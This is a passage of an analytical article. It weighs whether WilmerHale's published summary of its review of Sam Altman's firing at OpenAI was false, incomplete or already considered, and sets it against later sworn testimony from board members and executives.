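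Zilis criticized the review, testifying that what concerned her "more than anything else" about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

But she had left the board months before the firing and had no part in the review. Her complaint also applies more to the Special Committee, which decided what to publish, than to the firm.

### False, incomplete or already weighed

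The evidence makes it unlikely that the summary and the testimony differ because the published findings were false. People on both sides of the firing confirmed what WilmerHale had found about the process, and the directors gave the same reasons under oath that the firm had attributed to them. The exception is the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The committee never published the standard it used for that judgment, so no witness could have shown it to be true or false.

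The testimony shows that the findings were incomplete. The committee left out a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, a second memo about Brockman, and the role of two senior executives. These were central to the decision WilmerHale was investigating, though a short announcement has to leave out a lot.

The investigators may also have weighed all of this and found it insufficient. The summary could still be incomplete, since the committee could have received a full analysis and published very little of it. WilmerHale very likely knew about the memo on Altman, even though it was sent in a disappearing email, because the firm interviewed Sutskever and had input from Toner and McCauley, who had received the memo. Toner and McCauley also said they had told the investigators about deception, so it is hard to believe that the lawyers never considered whether Altman had lied.

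They could have found the evidence insufficient because they thought the accusations were unproven, and Eddy's questions to Sutskever show how they could have reached that conclusion. Or they might have believed some of the accusations but thought them too minor to require Altman's removal. Murati's account of the safety-review conversation makes the second possibility somewhat more likely, because Altman had spoken to her directly and she had checked with Kwon.

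But she gave that account under oath after she had left OpenAI. She still worked for Altman when WilmerHale conducted its interviews, and one witness complained that the firm offered no confidential way to share information. If she was more guarded then, Sahni and Levin may have had weaker evidence than the jurors did two years later. Their interview notes would probably show whether that was so.
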